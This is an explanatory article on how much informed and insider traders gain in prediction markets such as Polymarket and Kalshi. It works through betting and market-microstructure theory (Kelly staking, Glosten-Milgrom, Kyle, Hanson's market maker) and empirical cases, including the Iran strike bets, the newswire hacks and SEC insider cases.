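# How much informed traders gain in prediction markets, and what news stories reveal about inside information

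## What is an informed trader, and who trades against one?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts tied to future events, such as an election result or a military strike. An informed trader is anyone whose estimate of the outcome is better than the market price. Some have studied the question harder than other people, and some have information the public does not.

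On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Seventy-one minutes before the news broke, an account called Magamyman placed its first trade in a contract on the prediction market Polymarket on whether the US would strike by that day. The price implied a 17% chance. Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a legal and statistical study of such trades, puts the account's profit at about $553,000. Quartz reported a stake of $87,000. At 17 cents a contract, that buys roughly 512,000 contracts and yields a profit of about $425,000 if they pay out, close to the $431,146 that the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported for the strike alone. The $553,000 probably includes other bets. Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026) attributes it to trades on Iran and on Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, whom the attack killed.

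The buyer may have known something the sellers didn't. It is harder to understand why the sellers sold about half a million contracts at about 17 cents each, just over an hour before the news made them worth close to a dollar.

### Contracts, exchanges and bookmakers

What they sold was a binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A buyer at 17 cents risks 17 cents to gain 83, and breaks even in the long run if such events happen 17 times in a hundred. Hence the habit of reading the price as a probability. It is a rough reading. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and found that prices on political events sit too close to 50 cents. A political contract at 70 cents, a week before it settles, corresponded to a chance of about 83%. A trader who knew of that tilt would have had an edge of some 13 cents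 before fees without knowing any secret. (The edge is the gap between the correct probability and the price, and it equals the expected profit on each contract.)

Prices come from an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. Suppose the cheapest offer is 1,000 contracts at 17 cents and the next is 5,000 at 18. Someone who wants 3,000 at once gets the first 1,000 at 17 and the rest at 18, and the lowest price on offer is now 18 cents. Large buyers raise the price they pay in this way, and a market's liquidity is the amount they can buy before the price moves far. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of Polymarket, calls the person whose order is waiting the maker and the person who accepts it the taker. Because the maker commits first, the maker bears the risk that the taker knows more, which economists call adverse selection.

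On an exchange such as Polymarket, Kalshi or the British site Betfair, customers trade with one another, and the company typically earns its money from fees. A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet, so it loses money directly to customers who know too much. Bookmakers commonly respond by cutting the stakes they accept from people who keep winning. Makers on an exchange can't do this because they seldom know who is buying.

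Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets. Polymarket's most popular exchange is based in Panama, as Michigan Public (2026) reported in April, and Americans can reach it only through a virtual private network, which hides their location. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, so every trade is public, along with the wallet, or account, used to make it. The ledger doesn't include names, and one person may use several wallets or several people may share one. Kalshi knows who its customers are, but the trade records in Le's data include only the price, size, time and direction of each trade, not who made it. An outside researcher can therefore follow one Polymarket account from bet to bet, which is hard to do on Kalshi without the company's help. But a Polymarket wallet doesn't fully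 hide its owner. "It's not anonymous," the company's chief legal officer, Neal Kumar, wrote after the first American charges over trading there.

### Insider, skilled outsider, lucky gambler

Those charges concern an alleged insider, meaning an informed trader whose advantage comes from nonpublic information. In *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*, the Justice Department alleges that Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army soldier, made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the timing of the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. He has not been convicted, and his trial is scheduled to open on 7 December 2026, according to *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (Cohen, 2026).

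A skilled outsider uses only public information, but uses it better or faster than others. Nechepurenko (2026), who compares methods for detecting informed trading in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, mentions basketball bettors who specialise in injury news and weather modellers who trade on hurricanes. A skilled outsider betting on Iran might have spent months watching deadlines and aircraft movements. NDTV reported a claim by cryptocurrency watchers that Magamyman had made 88 predictions about Iran since October 2024, all on strikes, deadlines and flashpoints. That record could belong to a specialist, or to a gambler who bet on strikes so often that one of the bets was bound to come shortly before a real one.

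A lucky gambler wins without having an edge. If a thousand people each buy a fairly priced 17-cent contract on a separate event, about 170 of them will win, and reporters write about the winners.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues at London Business School and Yale tried to separate luck from skill across 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. According to Nechepurenko, they replayed each account's history 10,000 times, keeping its events, prices, trade sizes and dates but randomly choosing whether the account bought or sold in each event. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the replays. Only 3.14% of accounts passed, while another 29% made money without passing. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed skill, and that about 60% of the lucky winners later began to lose.

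This test doesn't work for an insider with a single secret, though, because it needs repeated bets. The researchers' main analysis covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events. The test classified three suspicious accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal just before his capture as lucky winners. Passing the test also doesn't show where a trader's skill comes from, since a good basketball bettor and an official with a steady supply of secrets can produce the same record.

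An older idea in finance, market efficiency, helps distinguish insiders from skilled outsiders. A market is efficient with respect to some information if its prices already reflect it. In the semi-strong form of efficiency, which Eugene Fama discussed in his 1970 review *Efficient Capital Markets*, prices reflect all public information. In the strong form, they reflect private information as well. A skilled outsider has an edge only where the semi-strong form fails, but an insider can have one even where it holds, as long as the strong form fails. So 17% may have been the right price for a strike on Iran given what the public knew, but a bad price at which to sell to someone who knew the plan.

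### Why would anyone take the other side?

In theory, perhaps nobody should trade against an informed trader. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop and wonders whether to speculate on it. Suppose that traders dislike risk, agree about how to interpret news, and have already traded until no further exchange could benefit one person without hurting another. Milgrom and Stokey proved that when private information then arrives, these traders will still make no trade, provided each knows that the others find the deal acceptable, knows that the others know it, and so on without end (common knowledge). Nobody needs to trade for insurance or cash any more, so the only motive left is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is a bad one. The economist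 Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's line about refusing to join any club that would have him.

Their numerical example illustrates the reasoning. Two traders, here called Ann and Ben, each have only partial information about a signal that takes one of five values. The table gives the probability of every combination of signal and outcome.

| Signal | Event happens | Event does not happen | What Ann sees | What Ben sees |
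|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true signal is 3 and a contract on the event costs 50 cents. Ann sees "3 or 4", puts the chance of the event at two-thirds, and wants to buy. Ben sees "2 or 3", puts the chance at one-third, and wants to sell. If they are naive, they trade. They trade even if each first checks whether the other would accept based on the other's own signal, because the other would accept in every case that each considers possible.

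Now suppose Ann and Ben each infer all they can from the other's willingness to trade. At signal 1, Ben would know that the event was 80% likely and would never sell. So if Ann saw "1 or 2" and Ben was willing to sell, she would infer signal 2, where the chance is only 25%, and would refuse to buy. By the same logic, Ben would refuse to sell on seeing "4 or 5". Ann knows this, so when she sees "3 or 4" and Ben is willing to sell, she infers signal 3, where the chance is exactly one half and the contract is worth the 50 cents it costs. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she will refuse to buy.

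Milgrom and Stokey concluded that profitable speculation on private information is impossible among such traders, which is hard to reconcile with the $553,000 gain. Their argument depends heavily on what they call rational expectations. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on an economics blog, objects that this assumption lets every trader calculate the equilibrium price in advance, and so removes the need to explain how a price forms. The objection seems fair, but the theorem is still useful as a list of conditions, at least one of which must have failed wherever real people trade against someone better informed.

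Economists usually explain that many people trade for reasons unrelated to better information, and call them noise traders. They may bet for fun, out of loyalty to a candidate, or because they wrongly think they know something. Others trade to hedge. A shipping firm might buy contracts on a military strike as insurance against the closure of a strait, and accept an average loss as the premium. Tom Rietz, a finance professor quoted by the Tippie College of Business (2026), says insiders can profit at the expense of both hedgers and uninformed traders. Noise traders also make informed trades harder to notice. Michigan Public reported that half a billion dollars was traded on Polymarket over the date of an American strike. Since $87,000 is less than 0.02% of that, a maker with an offer at 17 cents had little reason to suspect that particular taker.

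*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorts customers of Kalshi's 2024 election markets by how often they traded, which gives some idea of who loses. Customers who made a single trade paid prices that implied a 43.8% chance of winning, but won 27.5% of the time. Those who made between two and ten trades won 54.9% of positions whose prices implied 48.9%, so small customers as a class were not the losers. Customers with more than 5,000 trades, who accounted for 79% of the volume, paid close to fair prices. These gaps are weak evidence of differences in skill, because contracts on one election tend to win and lose together, and the one-time customers may have favoured the losing side.

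Without noise traders, there might be little information to trade on. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, a study of sports betting, argues that noise traders push prices away from their proper values, but that if they left, informed trading would be less profitable and fewer people would collect information. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this idea in 1980 in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's return. Those who don't pay can still watch the price, which rises when informed traders buy. But the price also moves with random changes in supply, so it reveals only part of what the informed traders know. As more people pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of having paid shrinks, until paying and not paying are equally attractive.

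Take away the noise and the model breaks down. The price would then reveal everything, so nobody would pay for information that the price displayed for nothing. Yet if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and it would be worth somebody's while to pay. A market with costly information therefore cannot be perfectly efficient. Grossman and Stiglitz wrote of an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", and for a model with normally distributed returns they calculated its size. Where some traders pay and others do not,

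1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

Here ρ² measures how closely the price tracks the costly information (1 means perfectly), *a* is the traders' aversion to risk, *c* is the cost of the information, and *n* is its quality, or how much of the return it explains relative to what stays unpredictable. With *n* = 1 and *a* × *c* = 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. If the information costs nothing, ρ² is 1. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because extra noise hides informed trades better, which attracts more informed traders until the price is as informative as before.

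Grossman and Stiglitz explain why a market must leave some profit for research. Their argument best fits the skilled outsider, who pays for data, spends evenings on a hurricane model, and would stop if the work earned nothing. A soldier who learns of an operation by taking part in it has information that costs him nothing to collect, though he may go to prison for using it. The argument does not settle whether a market must also leave a profit for him.

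### One bet and the whole market

An insider's winnings on one bet depend on the size of their edge, the market's liquidity and how much they are willing to risk. Insiders' total winnings from the market also depend on how many insiders there are, and a single spectacular case is almost no evidence of that number.

Estimates of total insider profit look small or large depending on the comparison. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 Polymarket accounts as suspected insiders because each opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. Nechepurenko reports that these accounts made a mean profit of about $15,000 and a median of $2,758. The mean implies a total of about $29 million, or about 0.2% of the $13.76 billion traded in the sample. This rule can include lucky newcomers, and it excludes insiders who used old accounts. Mitts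 and Ofir used a different screen and a slightly later period, and found $143 million of anomalous profit across 210,718 suspicious pairings of a wallet with a market. That averages about $680 a pairing, far below $553,000. They consider the total almost certainly too low, but acknowledge that some of the flagged trading may be coincidence. "The scope of that problem is open for debate," Mitts says in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*.

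## How much is private information worth in theory?

An edge can never exceed $1 a contract, so the difference between a profit of $680 and one of $553,000 comes mostly from how many contracts the trader bought. Researchers in betting theory and finance have long studied how many contracts an insider should want, and how many other traders will sell before the price reflects the insider's information.

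### The edge on one contract

Suppose a contract costs *p* and the correct probability of the event is *q*. The buyer gains 1 − *p* with probability *q* and loses *p* with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected profit is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a trader who knows the event's correct probability, *q*, can buy the contract at price *p* and earn *q* − *p* on average. At a price of 17 cents and a correct probability of 90%, the average profit is 73 cents per contract. If *q* is below *p*, the trader can instead buy the opposite contract at 1 − *p* and earn *p* − *q* on average.

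The *q* in this formula is the correct probability, which may differ from what the trader believes. A trader has an edge as long as their belief and the correct probability are on the same side of the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give the example of a forecaster who believes 90% when the price is 50 cents and the correct probability is 60%. This forecaster is further from the correct probability than the market is, but still buys and makes an average of 10 cents a contract.

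Large orders earn less per contract, and Gu and colleagues subtract the extra cost as a "liquidity loss". For the earlier order of 3,000 contracts at 17 and 18 cents, the loss is $20, which is trivial compared with the expected profit of about $2,190. The loss grows quickly once an order is large enough to exhaust the order book.

### How much to stake

Betting everything on each good opportunity gives the highest expected profit, but the first loss ends the game. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. Wins and losses multiply a bettor's wealth, so this means maximising the average logarithm of wealth. For a binary contract the best fraction to stake is

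f = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that a win then multiplies the bettor's wealth by *q*/*p*, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The average growth in the logarithm of wealth is therefore

g = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

On this scale +0.69 means doubling and −0.69 means halving.

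For a trader who believes that the event in the same 17-cent contract is 90% likely, the stake is 0.73/0.83, or 88% of the trader's money. A win multiplies wealth by 5.3, and a loss leaves 12% of it. If the belief is correct, log growth averages about +1.29 per bet, equivalent to multiplying wealth by 3.6 each time.

Now suppose the true probability is only 50%. The contract is still underpriced by 33 cents, but wins and losses are now equally likely, and one of each turns $100 into $64. Log growth is about −0.22 per bet, so wealth typically shrinks by a fifth each time. A trader who wins five bets out of ten ends with about a tenth of the starting money. The average over all possible runs of ten bets is about 21,000 times the starting money, but almost all of that comes from rare runs in which nearly every bet wins.

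An insider who overrates a tip can therefore go broke on a series of bets that each have a positive expected return. The expected return is positive whenever the true probability is above 17%, but staking 88% of wealth makes it grow over time only if that probability is above 56%. At a true probability of 50%, the right stake would have been 40%, giving log growth of +0.29.

The gap between +0.29 and −0.22 is the relative entropy between the truth and the trader's belief, a measure from information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The growth rate *g* is the relative entropy between the truth and the price. A Kelly bettor's long-run growth therefore equals the market's error minus the bettor's own, both measured as relative entropy. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves a similar result for investors who trade continuously,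 and *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) uses the measure to calculate the cost of misjudging either the probability or the stake. A trader on the right side of the price has an edge, but a Kelly bettor's money grows in the long run only if the bettor's belief is also closer to the truth than the price is.

Many practitioners protect themselves by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to moving one's belief part of the way towards the price and then staking the full Kelly amount. In the example, half the Kelly stake is 44%, which is the full stake for a belief of 53.5%. Log growth is then +0.97 if the tip deserves 90% confidence and +0.28 if it deserves 50%. Compared with the full stake, the half stake gives up about a quarter of the growth in the first case and avoids shrinking wealth in the second.

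Gu and colleagues found the same problem with forecasts by AI models. They simulated bets based on 94,453 forecasts about events on Kalshi and Polymarket, using the prices of the time. For three of the five models in their main comparison, Kelly stakes returned between 107 and 139 percentage points less than stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price. For the other two, the Kelly returns varied too much to support a conclusion.

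The analysis so far concerns repeated bets, but many insiders have only one secret. Kelly accepted that if the betting stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He also imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. A soldier with one tip, a modest sum to risk and a salary to fall back on is closer to this gambler than to one who lives off a growing bankroll.

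### Kelly's private wire

Kelly, who published in the Bell telephone company's technical journal, arrived at his formula by thinking about inside information. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is always right, he bets everything each time and doubles his money.

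Suppose instead that the wire is right 90% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but the chance of surviving 20 bets is only 12%, and it falls towards zero as the betting continues. The best stake is 80% of the gambler's money, which then grows by about 44% a bet. In logarithms to base 2, that is a growth rate of 0.53, which is also the number of bits of information each message carries, by the measure Claude Shannon had introduced eight years earlier.

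Kelly proved that the most a tip can add to a gambler's growth rate equals the information it carries about the outcome. This holds even when the odds are wrong, as long as the track takes no cut. The gambler may also profit from the bad odds, but the tip still adds the same amount. Kelly suggested that the wire carrying the tips could stand for "the totality of inside information available to the investor".

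His result implies that a regular source is worth most where the public is most uncertain, although the most valuable single message is that something unlikely is about to happen. If a perfect wire reports on events that the market correctly prices at 17 cents, the message is yes in 17% of cases, and the gambler's money grows 5.9-fold. In the other 83% the message is no, and the gambler buys the opposite contract at 83 cents for a gain of 20%. Log growth averages 0.46, or about 58% a bet, whereas a perfect wire on 50-cent events doubles the gambler's money every time.

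Kelly assumed that the gambler could bet any amount at the original odds. Someone who started with $1,000 and doubled it every week would have about $1 billion after 20 weeks, but their bets would have moved the odds long before then.

### Sellers who expect insiders

The odds move partly because sellers know that insiders exist. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) modelled a dealer who posts one price for selling a single unit and a lower price for buying one. Customers arrive one at a time, and the dealer can't tell which are informed. Competition holds the dealer's expected profit at zero, so gains from ordinary customers must cover losses to informed ones. The dealer makes those gains through the spread, the gap between the two prices, which exists in this model even if the dealer has no other costs.

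Their numerical example adapts easily to a binary contract. Let α be the share of customers who know the outcome, and let the rest buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price. If the public probability is *p*, the dealer's selling price *A* satisfies

αp(1 − A) = ½(1 − α)(A − p)

The left side is the expected loss to insiders, who buy only when the event will happen. The right side is the expected gain from ordinary buyers. If *p* is 0.17 and 10% of customers are insiders, the dealer sells at 20.0 cents and buys at 14.4. If 30% are insiders, the dealer sells at 27.6 cents and buys at 9.9.

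The first insider to arrive therefore pays 20 cents instead of 17, and later ones pay more because the dealer raises the estimated probability after every purchase. With 10% insiders, each purchase multiplies the odds on the event by 1.22. Once purchases outnumber sales by 19, the price is above 90 cents.

Ordinary customers may also refuse a bad price. Glosten and Milgrom showed that trade can then stop, because each price rise drives away some of the people whose losses funded the insiders' gains. If ordinary customers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and twice the fair price, the dealer in the 17-cent contract has no break-even selling price once insiders exceed about 14% of customers. Without trade, the price can't reflect the insiders' information, so the dealer can't resume selling until the insiders leave or the news comes out some other way.

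Kalshi and Polymarket have no appointed dealer, but every maker with a standing offer faces the same problem. The economist Hyun Song Shin later applied similar reasoning to bookmakers. In *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, Dalen (2026) proposes measuring adverse selection by how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers moves in the taker's direction after a trade. Dalen has tried the measure only on simulated data, and on real data it would also pick up trades by skilled outsiders who merely read the news quickly. The spread has the same limitation, as Glosten and Milgrom acknowledged.

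### An insider who hides

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, customers trade one unit at a time, but a real insider also decides how much to buy. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models that decision. A single insider knows what an asset will be worth and submits an order at the same time as noise traders, whose orders are random. Market makers see only the combined total, which they use to estimate the asset's value and set the price.

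Suppose market makers expect the asset to be worth $50, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 units. An insider who knows that the true value is $60 should buy 1,000 units. The price then rises to $55 on average, and the insider makes about $5,000. If the insider ordered 2,000 units instead, the average price would rise to $60 and the insider would earn nothing.

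In a single auction, half of the private information enters the price, meaning that the variance of the market makers' estimate falls by half. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, extra noise doesn't change how informative the price is. If noise trading doubles, the insider buys twice as much, because the extra noise hides the larger order, and makes twice the profit. If the gap between price and value doubles, profit quadruples, because the insider buys twice as many units and earns twice as much on each.

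Kyle then let trading continue through the day. The insider now splits the order into many small pieces, and the price drifts towards $60 at a steady average rate. By the close, the price reflects everything the insider knew. The insider's expected profit is about $10,000 in the example, twice as much as in the single auction, because the early pieces trade before the later ones have moved the price.

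Kyle's asset has a normally distributed value, so his figures don't transfer exactly to a contract worth either $0 or $1. His insider also has no rivals and knows when trading will end. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* instead lets the announcement come at a random time. The insider then has no deadline for trading on the secret, and it is no longer clear that the price will ever reflect all of it. This matters for prediction markets because a trader who knows the hour of an attack can plan purchases around it, while one who knows only that an attack is coming has to weigh waiting for a better price against the risk that the news breaks first.

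### A market maker with a fixed budget

In some markets a program sets the prices, which makes it easy to calculate the most an insider can earn. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed a market maker that always offers a price and adjusts it after each trade. A trader who moves the probability of an outcome from an old value to a new one receives *b* ln(new/old) if that outcome occurs. A sponsor covers the losses and chooses *b*, which determines how many contracts it takes to move the price.

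An insider who pushes the price from *p* to 1 therefore earns at most *b* ln(1/*p*). With *b* at $1,000 and a starting price of 17 cents, the limit is $1,772. The table shows how an insider's profit approaches this limit when the event happens.

| Price pushed from 17 cents to | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit | Return on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 738 | $170 | $568 | 333% |
| 50 cents | 1,586 | $507 | $1,079 | 213% |
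| 90 cents | 3,783 | $2,116 | $1,667 | 79% |
| 99 cents | 6,181 | $4,419 | $1,762 | 40% |

Pushing the price from 90 to 99 cents costs another $2,300 and adds $95 of profit. An insider with limited money, or with any doubt about the tip, would stop earlier.

An insider who believes the probability is 90% should stop buying at 90 cents. If the event then fails to happen, the insider loses the full $2,116. If 90% is correct, the expected profit is $1,288, which is *b* times the Kelly growth rate of 1.29 from the earlier example, because both calculations produce the relative entropy between the true probability and the price. If the true probability is 50%, the insider expects to lose about $225 on this purchase, because the last contracts cost far more than the 50 cents they are worth.

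Most of the $1,772 comes from other traders. When a binary market opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or $693. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives this bound for any number of outcomes. The remaining $1,079 comes from the traders who earlier pushed the price down from 50 cents to 17.

No formula caps an insider's profit on the order books of Kalshi and Polymarket, because makers can add or withdraw offers at any time. Hanson's rule still gives a sense of scale. A market maker using it would need a *b* of at least $240,000 to pay an insider $425,000, roughly what Magamyman's stake at 17 cents would have earned.

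### Large returns, small totals

The table below shows how much complete certainty is worth at different prices. The middle column applies to a bet too small to move the price, and the last column to an insider who makes the largest possible profit from Hanson's market maker.

| Price | Profit per dollar on a small bet | Maximum profit with *b* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | $0.25 | $223 |
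| 50 cents | $1.00 | $693 |
| 17 cents | $4.88 | $1,772 |
| 5 cents | $19.00 | $2,996 |
| 1 cent | $99.00 | $4,605 |

An insider's percentage return rises steeply as the event becomes less likely, but the total profit rises slowly. A fall in the price from 17 cents to 1 cent multiplies the return on a small bet by 20 but the maximum profit by only 2.6. Total profit depends much more on liquidity. Doubling *b* doubles the maximum profit in Hanson's market, just as doubling the noise trading doubles the insider's profit in Kyle's. An insider can therefore earn a very high percentage return but little money on an obscure contract. Large profits should occur mainly in contracts that attract many uninformed traders.

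Returns should also be highest on well-kept secrets. If ten officials know about an operation and three have already bought, the fourth pays a price that already reflects much of what they all know. Returns also depend on how closely the tip matches the contract. Suppose an official learns that a strike is 90% likely within the month, but only 40% likely by the deadline of a contract priced at 17 cents. A contract covering the whole month at the same price would give the official an edge of 73 cents and log growth of 1.29, compared with 23 cents and 0.15 on the dated contract.

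## What happens when people trade on tomorrow's news?

An insider who reads a secret document still has to work out how it will affect the price. Kelly's gambler didn't have this problem, because his wire gave him the result of the game he was betting on. A company's shares can fall on the day it announces record profits if investors expected more. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb once suggested that an investor who received the next day's news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year.

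### Students with tomorrow's front page

In November 2023, Victor Haghani and James White of the investment firm Elm Wealth tested Taleb's idea on 118 young adults, most of them graduate students of finance or business. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes the experiment. Each participant received $50 and saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, with the market prices blacked out. After reading a Wednesday paper, for example, a participant could bet on a rise or fall in US shares and in 30-year government bonds at Monday's closing prices. The bets closed at Tuesday's closing prices, so the participant saw the news about 36 hours early.

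All 15 days came from the more volatile half of trading days. A third had an employment report, and another third had an announcement from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Students could bet up to 50 times their money on each market and kept whatever they had at the end, up to $100.

Players took home $51.62 on average, a gain of 3.2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 45% lost money, 16% went bust and 20% reached the $100 limit. Some of those who went bust owed money they didn't have to repay. Counting part of those debts would reduce the average gain to zero, although the limit also cut off some winnings.

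One cause was that the students misjudged how markets would react. They got the direction right on 51.5% of 2,067 trades, barely better than chance. They were right 56% of the time on bonds but only 48% of the time on shares, where they placed 40% more trades. Even these results may overstate the value of the news. Journalists tend to call an employment report "weak" if bond prices rose after it, so the wording of a front page can reveal some of the price movement that was blacked out.

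The other cause was bet size. The average bet on shares was 13 times the student's money, and the average bet on bonds was 10 times. On 17 occasions a student bet 100 times their money across the two markets, with nearly an even chance of losing everything in a day. Students didn't bet more on the days when they were more often right.

Haghani and White separated the two causes by recalculating the results with the same guesses but different stakes. They set every bet at six times the student's money for shares and eight times for bonds, roughly what the Kelly criterion recommends to someone who expects to be right 55% of the time. With these stakes, nobody would have gone bust, and only 4% of students would have lost more than half their money, compared with 28% in the real game. But the average gain would have risen only to 10%. This suggests that reckless stakes caused most of the heavy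 losses, but that the low average gain was due more to poor guesses.

The pages did contain information useful for trading. Haghani and White tried a simple rule of selling bonds when most of the news pointed to faster growth or higher inflation, buying them when it pointed the other way, and not betting when the news was balanced. This rule would have been right on 64% of bond trades, and a similar rule for shares would have been right on 58% of share trades. Together, they would have multiplied the starting money by 2.4. Haghani and White presumably wrote the rules knowing how the markets had moved, so hindsight may have improved the results.

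Elm Wealth also invited five veteran traders to play, including the head of trading at one of the largest US banks and the founder of a large hedge fund. The veterans were right 63% of the time and gained 130% on average. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on others. Elm Wealth attributes their gains mostly to bet sizing, but its own figures suggest that accuracy mattered at least as much. With the same moderate stakes, the students' guesses would have earned 10% and the more accurate rule about 140%.

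Five hand-picked veterans are a weak comparison because they made only about 100 trades between them, all on the same 15 days. The best of them multiplied their money by 5.6, and the other four gained about 48% on average. They played without supervision, and people who had traded through those years might have remembered how the market moved on a particular day. Still, their results are a reasonable guide to what a skilled reader might do. Elm Wealth calculates that someone who is right 60% of the time should pay at most 21% of their wealth for the 15 front pages.

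### Stolen press releases

Haghani and White acknowledge that their players might have done much better with news about individual companies. Russian and Ukrainian hackers got such news between 2010 and 2015 by breaking into Business Wire, Marketwired and PR Newswire, the three largest services that distribute companies' press releases. They stole more than 150,000 releases, according to OODA Loop's *Press releases hacked to generate over $100 million in illegal trades*.

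American companies usually publish their quarterly earnings after the stock market closes at 4 p.m., but send the text to a newswire several hours earlier. The hackers sold these texts to traders, who sent them lists of the companies whose announcements they wanted. On 17 October 2013 the traders bought shares in Align Technology, which traded at about $43 to $46 that day and closed the next day at $57.98. Six months earlier they had bet against Edwards Lifesciences at about $82 to $86 a share, and the price closed the next day at $64.60.

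In *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2019) used the break-ins to measure how much inside information gets into stock prices. The hackers had access to Marketwired from 2010 to the end of 2013, to PR Newswire on and off until 2012, and to Business Wire for half of 2015. Since a company typically uses only one newswire, its earnings were exposed in some quarters and safe in others for reasons unrelated to its business. This let the researchers compare exposed announcements with safe ones in a sample of 43,991.

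If the price at 4 p.m. already reflects part of the news, it should move less overnight, once everyone can read the release. Akey and his colleagues compared overnight price movements with the earnings surprise, the gap between a company's earnings and analysts' forecasts. They found that prices responded about 15% less to a given surprise when the hackers had access. By the end of the next day, shares had moved equally far whether or not the hackers had access. *Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022), the journal version, therefore concludes that the hackers' trading put 15% more of the news into prices before its release.

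The timing supports this explanation. When the hackers had access, the afternoon price movement predicted the surprise about three times as strongly as usual. The morning movement, which came before most companies had sent their releases, predicted it no better than usual.

The 15% is an average over all exposed announcements, including many that the hackers never traded. *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2026) puts the figure as high as 50% for announcements in the regulator's cases. That is probably near the upper end, because prosecutors choose cases they can prove, and large price movements make a case easier to prove. The hackers' purchases may not explain the whole effect. In the few cases with detailed trading records, total volume rose by more than the known traders could have bought. Akey and his colleagues suspect that professional traders noticed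 the unusual activity and traded in the same direction.

The hackers made more than $100 million, but they were not especially good at finding the largest price movements. They could choose among thousands of companies, whereas an ordinary insider knows a secret about one. Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, examined the more than 1,000 announcements they traded on from 2011 to 2015. After an adjustment for liquidity, only 31% of their trades fell in the most extreme deciles of returns. If those deciles are the tenth of announcements with the highest returns and the tenth with the lowest, choosing at random would have scored 20%.

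Some of the other 69% of trades may have been right about the direction, but in shares that moved only moderately. Still, the hackers wanted the largest movements, and they had the full text of the news that would cause them.

Xie used these choices to estimate how clearly an earnings release signals the price response, and found a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4. If the ratio compares variances, as it commonly does, the release accounts for about 29% of the variation in the response. Another version of the abstract, on the Stanford Graduate School of Business profile page *Chloe L. Xie*, gives 0.6, which would mean about 38%. The estimate evidently depends on the details of the model, but under either figure the release leaves most of the response unexplained.

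Xie suggests two sources of noise. It is often unclear what investors were expecting, and investors interpret the same report differently. The traders seem to have understood this, because they avoided companies where either problem was severe. Akey and colleagues found that they also favoured releases in which the tone of the text matched the figures. The hackers could ignore an ambiguous release and wait for a clear one, whereas the students had only 15 front pages and had to guess or pass on each.

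### Prosecuted insiders

Court records cover many more people. In *Chasing Private Information*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2017) collected 5,058 trades in 615 companies from cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Someone who opened a position on the day the insider first traded and closed it on the day after the news, both at the opening price, would have earned an average of more than 40% on good news and more than 20% on bad news, in about seven days. The insiders may have earned more, because 30% of the trades were in options, which magnify gains and losses.

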